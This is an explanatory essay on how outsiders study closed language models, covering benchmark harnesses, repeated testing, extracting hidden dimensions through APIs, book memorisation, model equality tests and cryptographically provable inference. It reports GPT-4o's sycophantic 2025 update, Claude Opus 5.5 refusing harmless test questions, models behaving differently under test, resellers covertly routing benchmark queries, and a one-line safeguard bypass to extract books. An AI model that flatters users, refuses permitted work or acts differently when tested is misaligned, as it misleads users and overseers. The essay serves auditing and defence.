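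The tracing also missed a great deal. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even in those examples, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The substitute does not fully reproduce the original model's activations, so the graphs include uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. When the researchers looked for signs that Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it, they found features for the planned word in about half the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the substitute may have had no feature for the word.

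These results establish that one small model, Haiku, has particular mechanisms. They don't show how often Haiku uses them, or whether another model with the same arithmetic score adds the same way.

### One model with two scores

For the larger commercial models of 2026, most public evidence still comes from tests, and the setup can change a score by far more than it did on MMLU. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based games in which a model must discover the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

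The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the earlier version from September, explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's "opaque reasoning state" from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The September model had an even wider gap:

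| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A researcher would conclude that extra reasoning greatly improves Astra's play if they used the standard harness, but that it hardly matters if they used the adapted one. Each conclusion is right for its setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure, which comes from the adapted harness.

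Outsiders can also read less of the reasoning behind the higher score, because the adapted harness passes along reasoning that testers cannot inspect. ARC Prize saw enough of Astra's notes to report that the model wrote game rules in logical form and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Such notes may be better evidence than Haiku's account of its addition, since a model can use them to choose its next move, whereas Haiku explained itself after answering. A tester could check whether the model uses a note by altering it and seeing if the next move changes, though this would not reveal how the model turns the note into a move.

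Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, was impressed by these symbolic notes. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that it was disappointing that so little was known about how the system works, and that this made him less confident about what it can and cannot do. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is.

Michaelov and colleagues note that results can also depend on the hardware, the software version and quantization (storing weights with fewer digits to save memory). Providers of closed models rarely disclose any of these. Some products also adapt to a customer's past conversations, so two people who run the same test may be testing slightly different systems.

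### Asking the same easy question many times

Testers can learn more from outputs by repeating questions and varying them slightly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, with no system prompt or outside tools.

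The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If c of the six runs on a question are correct, the chance that four of the six, picked at random, are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Five correct runs out of six give 83% on the single-try measure but 5/15, or 33%, on this one. The score for a family is the product of the results for its four questions. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

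Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The real models did better because their errors clustered on certain questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail other variants in the same family. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, and also note that these models solved nearly every family at least once. But one success in 16 tries is a very low standard, and an easier variant can supply it. A model that gets one variant wrong six times out of six may well lack something that variant requires.

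The 86% also isn't an estimate of everyday reliability, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Nearly all the models they then tested were newer than the ones used to select the questions. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they answered each question once and never saw the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

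### What error patterns reveal

Changing the conditions of a test can separate models that look alike. Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with less reasoning before each answer:

| Model | Correct on one try, full effort | 16 in a row, full effort | 16 in a row, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
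| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |

At full effort, the scores of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are too close to distinguish, given margins of error of more than five points. At low effort, Sol's score drops by 18 points and Neon's does not drop. The comparison is rough because "low" does not mean the same amount of reasoning for each provider. Still, it shows customers a difference that the headline scores do not, and making it did not require access to the weights.

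The same approach can show where written reasoning helps. With less written reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. This fits the analysis of wrong answers, in which an AI judge attributed 73% to errors in visual perception. A second judge from another company chose the same cause in 84% of cases. In 132 cases, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, it worked out the correct result in its response but then gave a different final answer.

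Repeated testing can also reveal some effects of the software around a model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on the 16-in-a-row measure, partly because refusals blocked some of its responses to harmless questions. Counting those refusals as correct raises the score to 67.4%. A tester can separate the refusals from other responses because the interface labels them.

Behavioural evidence is much weaker when two mechanisms would produce the same errors. Suppose a model answers 36 + 59 with 85. It may have used the school method and failed to carry the 1, or it may have used two paths, as Haiku does, and found the right last digit but underestimated the size of the sum. A thousand more errors of exactly 10 would not show which explanation is right. Suppressing the features for the estimated size might, but that requires white-box access. Every behavioural comparison also assumes that the model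 acts the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is not always true.

Kelly and colleagues describe a family of four spatial questions in which 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 runs, but failed the other three only 11 times in total. The researchers had checked by hand that the variant was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the others. The models come from three competing companies, so the shared failure might reflect similar training data, similar architectures or some odd detail of that one question. Testers could narrow down the cause by writing more variants and changing one detail at a time. They would need a model's activations to find where its computation goes wrong, and judging by results on Haiku, tracing might explain about one such prompt in four.

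## Recovering facts about a deployed model through its interface

Outsiders have measured a few properties of commercial models' weights exactly, even though the weights never left the providers' servers. They used application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers connect their software to a model and sometimes return numbers as well as text. In 2024, two research teams used these numbers to estimate the hidden dimensions of OpenAI models, and one team also copied the last layer of two models. Providers have since restricted what their APIs return, and newer methods are less precise and cost much more.

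### Counting dimensions from outside

A model gets its logits, z, by multiplying its final activation vector, h, by an output matrix, W:

z = W h

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final activations, h, by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, turns 8,192 activations into about 128,000 logits, so the logits cannot all vary independently. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this constraint to find the hidden dimensions (the length of h) of models whose weights they could not see.

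A toy model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows how this works. An outsider sees only the logits in the last three columns, and not the matrix or the activation vectors:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (3, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 2) | Prompt C, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | (2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| warm | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| hot | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| wet | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 5 |
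| dry | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −5 |

The logits for prompt C are a mixture of the logits for A and B. The outsider can work out the mixture from "cold" and "warm" alone:

6a + 2b = 10

4a + 3b = 5

The solution is a = 2 and b = −1. The same mixture correctly predicts 0 for "hot", 5 for "wet" and −5 for "dry". Every further prompt will also fit, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). With a hidden dimension of three, a third prompt would usually not fit. The outsider therefore keeps adding prompts until each new one is a mixture of the earlier ones. The number of independent prompts at that point is the hidden dimension.

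Real logits contain rounding errors, so the logits from one prompt are not an exact combination of those from other prompts. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a set of vectors and measures how much the vectors vary along each. The variation drops sharply where only rounding error is left, and the number of directions before the drop estimates the hidden dimension. On open-weight models, this method gave 2,047 for a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, and 8,192, give or take 2, for LLaMA 65B. It gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose official hidden dimension is 768. Carlini and colleagues found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions, so the method measures the dimensions in use, which can differ from the official specification.

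### Why the copy is never exact

The toy outsider can also try to reconstruct W, but more than one matrix fits the logits. Suppose somebody replaces every row (p, q) of the matrix with (p, p + q), and every activation vector (x, y) with (x − y, y). The row for "cold" becomes (2, 2) and the vector for prompt A becomes (2, 1). Their product is still 6, and every other logit in the table also stays the same. In general, for any invertible square matrix G:

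W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

Logits alone can therefore reveal W only up to an unknown linear transformation, G. The transformation preserves some relationships between rows. In both versions of the toy matrix, the row for "dry" is the negative of the row for "wet", and the row for "warm" is halfway between those for "cold" and "hot". However, lengths and angles can change. The rows for "cold" and "hot" are at right angles in the original but at 45° in the altered copy, so an investigator who compares tokens by the angles between their rows could draw false conclusions from the copy.

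*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, a 2025 paper, explains that a full set of output probabilities reveals the final activation vector, again up to a linear transformation. A probe is often a weighted sum of activations, and such a probe could also work on the transformed vectors because its weights can be adjusted to match. For example, any weighted sum of x and y can be rewritten as a weighted sum of x − y and y.

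In *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes given only the 20 highest logits could predict attributes of the input that the question had not asked about. The probes did better than chance with as few as 100 data points. The best hidden layers contained more of this information than these logits did.

### What researchers extracted in 2024

No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the score of any token they chose. A large bias, B, could push an unlikely token, i, into the visible five. If R is the token that was most likely to begin with, and y stands for the log probabilities that come back, then:

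z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

The formula works because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. Repeating the query for the rest of the vocabulary gives every logit relative to R.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five models and confirmed that every hidden dimension they found was correct:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full output matrix |
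|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 1106) | found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full matrix only for Ada and Babbage, and then deleted the data. They estimated the cost for the other three models but did not attempt the extraction. The output matrix is also a small part of a model. In Llama 3.1 70B, it would be about 1.5% of the weights.

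Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of output probabilities from a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted data can only add false dimensions. The guess is reasonable, but OpenAI has not always used powers of two, since Babbage-002's confirmed figure is 1,536.

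Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, since most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 do. They added that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Their measurement established an upper limit on the hidden dimension, but the size estimate assumed that OpenAI had built its model like most others.

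### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day waiting period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the use of logit bias and log probabilities in the same query, which made the method much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic's interface had never offered logit bias, so it was not vulnerable.

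A provider could also mislead outsiders about the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768 by adding columns to its output matrix and feeding them random noise. The added columns did not noticeably change the model's predictions. A clear measurement of an uncooperative provider's model is therefore weaker evidence than the 2024 results, which OpenAI confirmed.

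Finlayson and colleagues hoped that providers would keep allowing this kind of access. They argued that customers could use it to notice unannounced changes to a model, and that knowing the hidden dimension would not let a competitor rebuild the model. Providers mostly restricted access instead.

### What the main interfaces return now

OpenAI's current flagship models return no log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for them, along with the temperature setting, whenever a model's reasoning is on. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra also requires reasoning, so under the same rule it would not return log probabilities.

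Other providers differ in whether they return log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked the models available through OpenRouter, which offers more than 500 models from many companies. It found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each step. These included every available model from xAI, the company behind Grok, and OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 series. In early 2026, Google's standard Gemini interface did not return log probabilities, but its Vertex AI cloud platform did (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026).

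Developers receive a few fields besides summaries of a model's reasoning. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens behind each answer and can return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that a developer's software can send it back with the next request. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and several of its recent models may refuse a request to reproduce their reasoning in the answer. An outsider can therefore see how much a model wrote before answering but cannot read the full reasoning.

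### Estimates from a single number and a stopwatch

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider could learn from an interface that returns one log probability per step, for the token the model has just produced. Their method, NightVision, uses prompts made of unusual characters, which lead a model to spread probability over many possible next tokens. It samples each prompt up to a million times, until many prompts have produced the same set of tokens. The log probabilities of those tokens form a table like the toy one, and the method estimates the number of independent rows.

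On 32 open-weight models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The largest errors were between 49% and 64%, probably because even a million samples per prompt did not reveal all the dimensions. The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues use for GPT-4.1, that would cost about $1.2 million, whereas finding the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had cost $200.

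NightVision estimates a model's depth from the time, t, that it takes to process a long prompt of n tokens:

t ≈ β · L · n² · d + α

Here L is the number of layers and d is the hidden dimension. The n² appears because attention compares the tokens with one another. Ellis and colleagues worked out the constants α and β from models with known dimensions, measured t for prompts of different lengths, and solved for L. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50% on average, even when the researchers supplied the correct hidden dimension.

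None of the 32 models was closed, and Ellis and colleagues did not test the timing method across the varied hardware and software that commercial providers use. The first stage also cannot run on GPT-6 Astra, because Astra returns no log probabilities. Even if the method had worked on Astra, it would not have settled the dispute over whether Astra is a looped transformer, because repeated layers take about as long to run as separate ones.

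### Memorised books

Long passages of a model's output can also reveal whether the model has memorised particular texts in its weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 had memorised copyrighted books. The researchers measured how much of each book a model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes produced entire books after they bypassed its safeguards, and in one case it reproduced 95.8% of the book by this measure.

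A model could not reproduce a long passage from a book by guessing. Even with a 90% chance of predicting each token from the context, it would get 1,000 consecutive tokens right less than once in 10^45 attempts. Unless the product had looked the book up or the prompt had supplied the text, the weights must have contained it in some form. Ordinary customers would have seen no sign of this, because safeguards are meant to prevent such output and standard benchmarks do not test whether a model can reproduce whole books. Memorised text is therefore a clear example of a hidden property that outsiders established without seeing the weights.

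Prompting a model to reproduce a text works much better for proving that the text is in its weights than for proving that it is absent, because a model that refuses or produces something else may still have memorised it. Investigators also need their own copy of a text to recognise it, so they cannot use this method to list everything a model has memorised. A successful extraction also does not show which weights store the text or how the model retrieves it.

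### Using open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers who cannot inspect a closed model often study an open-weight one and assume that the two are alike. How safe that assumption is depends on why the finding should carry over. Carlini and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA before using it on OpenAI's models. It worked on all of them because the same algebra applies to any model with the same kind of output layer. Most findings about open-weight models have no similar guarantee that they will hold for closed ones.

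*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses open-weight models to estimate the size of closed models from only the text the closed models produce. The method relies on obscure facts that a model cannot deduce, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. If the plausible years span five centuries, storing the right one takes about 9 bits. Research on transformers suggests that they can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so a model that knows more obscure facts probably has more weights.

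Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of model size for 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. To test the line, Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Li puts the margin of error at about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion weights means between roughly 330 billion and 3 trillion. Models that refuse many questions will look smaller than they are.

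These checks show that the line carries over from some open-weight models to others, but they cannot show that it holds for closed models, whose developers may have trained them on much more text about obscure subjects. This is less worrying because Li found that newer open-weight models did no better on these facts than older ones of the same size, even though training methods had improved considerably.

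For the timing method, one value of β worked reasonably well for most of the model families that Ellis and colleagues tested, but the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different one. The researchers could see this because they knew the true depth of those models. With a closed model, they could not have known it was an exception.

Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, sometimes using text that differs from the training data. Some tokens then rarely appear in that data, so training barely adjusts their embeddings. A model that receives one of these under-trained tokens may be unable to repeat it, or may respond with something unrelated. Few users notice, because these tokens usually correspond to strings that almost nobody types.

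An investigator who has a model's weights can search the whole vocabulary for tokens whose embeddings seem to have barely changed in training. Without the weights, the investigator would have to try more than 100,000 tokens one at a time. An open-weight model that uses the same tokenizer can provide a shortlist. The shortlist may be wrong for the closed model, because a token that was rare in one company's training data may have been common in another's, but the investigator can check each candidate by asking the closed model to repeat it.

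With that check, researchers use the stand-in to form hypotheses and test them on the closed model itself. Many findings about mechanisms have no equivalent check, and the small transformers trained on modular addition are a reason not to assume that they carry over to the closed model.

### What remains out of reach

The method of Carlini and colleagues reaches only the last layer. It works because multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted sums. If one activation vector is a weighted sum of two others, its logits are the same weighted sum of their logits. Earlier layers include steps that do not preserve weighted sums. ReLU, for example, turns 2 into 2 and −3 into 0, but it turns their sum, −1, into 0 instead of 2. One such step is enough to keep the method from reaching the next layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way around this.

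Even the last layer is hard to recover more precisely. Most models rescale the final activation vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the output matrix, which places the outputs on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. Finding that ellipse would remove about half of the unknown numbers in G. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) does this for a tiny model with a hidden dimension of 64. Computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so a model with 4,096 dimensions would take about 69 billion times as long.

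Carlini and colleagues suggested that rounding might also help identify the original matrix. Companies often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and in principle only one version of the matrix would consist entirely of such rounded values. Finding that version belongs to a class of problems that are extremely hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

Outsiders can see GPT-6 Astra's text output, response times, token counts and summaries of its reasoning. From these they can show that it has memorised a particular passage or estimate its size to within a factor of about three. They cannot see its weights or activations, so they cannot use these measurements to find out how it adds two numbers or whether a phrase nobody has typed would trigger hidden behaviour.

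## Checking which model produced a response

Findings about a model's weights apply to a product only while the product runs those weights. A provider can change a model without changing its name, and a reseller can pass requests to a cheaper model. Even unchanged weights can produce different replies if the software that runs them is faulty.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tests to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 did much better in June than in March. Michaelov and colleagues cite these prime-number results.

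The first version of the paper reported a far steeper fall for GPT-4, from 97.6% to 2.4%, on a test that contained only primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that a model unable to recognise primes would score 100% on such a test if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". They then tried composite numbers and found that each of the four versions mostly gave the same answer whatever the number. In their view, GPT-4 had switched its usual answer from "prime" to "composite" and had not lost any mathematical ability.

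Chen and colleagues then used 500 primes and 500 composites, which produced the figures of 84% for March and 51% for June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this test, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the March result does not. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to write out a chain of thought when asked.

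Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the coding test, on which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. The test did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct. The change would still have been a serious problem for a customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically.

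OpenAI offered the two versions of GPT-4 under separate dates, so nobody disputed that the model had changed. When a provider does not announce a change, outsiders can find it only by asking the same questions repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt, a growing record of ChatGPT's daily and monthly answers to questions from 21 benchmarks.

### Changes that providers' own tests missed

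On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company explained that its evaluations had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but the tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not include one for sycophancy, and it released the update. OpenAI suspected that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the reward that limited flattery.

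OpenAI had white-box access to both versions of GPT-4o, but its release tests did not measure the property that had changed.

A few months later, customers of Anthropic complained that Claude's replies had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure faults, so this time the weights were not the cause. From 5 August, its routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters. A software change released at about the same time exposed a compiler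 bug that could exclude the most probable tokens from selection.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that customers were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The routing fault was also easy to miss because it affected few requests at first. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, there is a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 test requests will go there. In real use, however, later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some customers got bad replies repeatedly while most noticed nothing.

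An auditor who inspected Sonnet 4's weights that August could have described them perfectly and still been wrong about what some customers were receiving.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) check what a service is running with a two-sample test, a standard statistical method. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies from each, and calculates whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution. Individual replies don't have to match, because sampling makes them vary even when the model is the same.

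The tests that worked best use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, it compares how similar replies are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

D = S(copy, copy) + S(service, service) − 2 · S(copy, service)

S is the average similarity between two replies, one drawn from each of the sources in brackets. Suppose both sources complete "The opposite of hot is" with one word. The trusted copy answers "cold" 90% of the time and "chilly" 10% of the time, while the service answers "cold" 70% of the time and "chilly" 30% of the time. If similarity is 1 for matching words and 0 otherwise, then:

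S(copy, copy) = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

S(service, service) = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

S(copy, service) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

D = 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08

If the two distributions were identical, D would be zero. With a limited number of replies, D will differ a little from zero by chance, so the tester needs a threshold. One common method is to pool all the replies, then repeatedly divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate D. If fewer than 5% of these random divisions give a D as large as the original D, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

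Gao and colleagues measured how often such tests detect altered models, for example those changed by quantization or by adding a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written). A test based on a simple string comparison had a median detection rate of 77.4% with an average of ten replies per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced a different distribution from the weights Meta had released. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would account for only one or two.

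The eleven results do not show that anyone swapped in another model. A provider would also fail the test if it quantized the weights or changed the sampling settings, and it might consider either a normal way to run the model.

The larger difficulty with closed models is that outsiders cannot run a trusted copy for comparison, as they can with Llama, which anyone can download. For GPT-6 Astra, they can compare OpenAI's service with its own earlier replies, or a reseller's service with OpenAI's, but they cannot compare either one with the weights that an auditor examined.

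### Resellers who have a reason to cheat

Customers who cannot buy a model directly, or who want a lower price, sometimes use "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to forward requests to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports equality tests on three such services across eight model configurations and four benchmarks. At one service, replies sold as GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's differed from the official models' replies on both AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A second method, LLMmap, which is meant to identify a model from its characteristic answers, broadly supported these results. A researcher who bought "GPT-5" from this service could have published findings about a different model.

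*Real Money, Fake Models* cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test compares only the replies the researchers sampled. A dishonest reseller could also prepare for such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines resellers that substitute another model only some of the time, or that recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model. It finds that methods based on text alone are weak against subtle or adaptive cheating.

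The formula for D shows why occasional substitution is hard to catch. If a service sends a fraction q of its requests to another model, D falls to q² times its value under full substitution. In the example above, full substitution gives 0.08, while substituting one reply in ten gives 0.0008. The tester then needs roughly 100 times as many replies to distinguish the difference from chance. The reseller saves only a tenth as much money but is much less likely to get caught.

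Log probabilities reveal smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues track a model by requesting a single token of output many times, averaging the log probabilities, and comparing the averages over time. Their method can detect a single step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but it cannot show what the training changed. Neither this method nor signatures based on a model's hidden dimension work on OpenAI's flagship models, which return no log probabilities.

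### Why running the model again is not enough

Somebody who has the weights could try a more direct check by running the same prompt again and comparing the replies. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain that two honest runs often give different results because of harmless numerical noise. Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In a common 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048:

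(2,048 + 1) − 2,048 = 0

(2,048 − 2,048) + 1 = 1

The order can vary with the type of chip and with the number of requests a server handles together. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ.

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method for separating this noise from real changes. It compares the provider's tokens, one position at a time, with those that a trusted copy would choose using the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices in sampling. Most tokens should then match, so a provider can change little about the weights or settings without being detected. A company can use the method to check its own servers, as can an auditor who has the weights. Customers of a closed model cannot use it because they have no trusted copy to run.

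### Proving a reply without revealing the weights

A cryptographic proof could give customers a similar check without giving them the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, describes a prototype called FlashProve. It belongs to a family of proofs known as zkSNARKs, which let one party show that it carried out a computation correctly while keeping some of the numbers secret. The process has four steps:

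1. The provider calculates a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and publishes it. A different set of weights would have a different fingerprint, and finding two sets that share one is not feasible.
2. The provider runs the model and sends the customer a reply.
3. Afterwards, the provider repeats the computation, records the steps, and generates a proof that those steps used the committed weights and led to that output.
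4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the input and the output.

The check in the fourth step takes far less work than running the model. An old shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, published by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s, shows how this is possible. Suppose somebody claims that A times B equals C, where the rows are:

A = (1, 2), (3, 4)

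B = (5, 6), (7, 8)

C = (19, 22), (43, 50)

The checker picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies it by B to get (17, 23). Multiplying that by A gives (63, 143). Multiplying r by C gives the same result, so the claim passes. If the last number in C were 51, C times r would be (63, 145), and the claim would fail. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows in the ordinary way takes about 550 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 200 million. A false claim can pass if the error cancels out when multiplied by r, but choosing the entries of r from a large range of numbers makes this very unlikely.

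In this example, the checker sees both matrices. FlashProve is more elaborate because it has to check committed numbers that the customer never sees. The provider also must not know the random choices in advance, or it could design an error that would pass the check. FlashProve uses hash functions to convert an interactive proof into one that needs no exchange between provider and checker (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). In such conversions, a hash of what the provider has already committed to replaces the checker's random choices.

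*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (Sun, 2026, in Chinese) is the most detailed press account of the technical report. Sun reports that the proof hides the model's weights and intermediate values but not its architecture. OpenAI therefore could not use FlashProve in this form on GPT-6 Astra without disclosing whether Astra is a looped transformer.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Meta. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token, and the work of proving grows with the number used. The preparation takes about 39 minutes. It then covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

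Sun also gives the published results for VerInf, an earlier open-source system that produced a proof for the same model:

| | FlashProve | VerInf |
|---|---|---|
| Proving hardware | one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | one DGX Spark, a desktop computer |
| Time to generate a proof | about 58 seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens | about 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Size of the proof | about 19 MB | 93.6 GB |
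| Time to check the proof | about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | about 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores |

The hardware and the proving tasks differed, so better cryptography accounts for less of the gain than it appears to in the table. For customers, the change in file size matters most, since few would download 93.6 GB to check one reply.

FlashProve is faster when it handles many requests together. It generated proofs for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 223 seconds, which gives the headline speed of 110 tokens per second. That figure includes prompt tokens. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token, so the system checked about one output token every nine seconds. Anthropic's team also tried checking every token of the replies. According to Sun, this took no measurable extra time and meant checking about 39 reply tokens per second.

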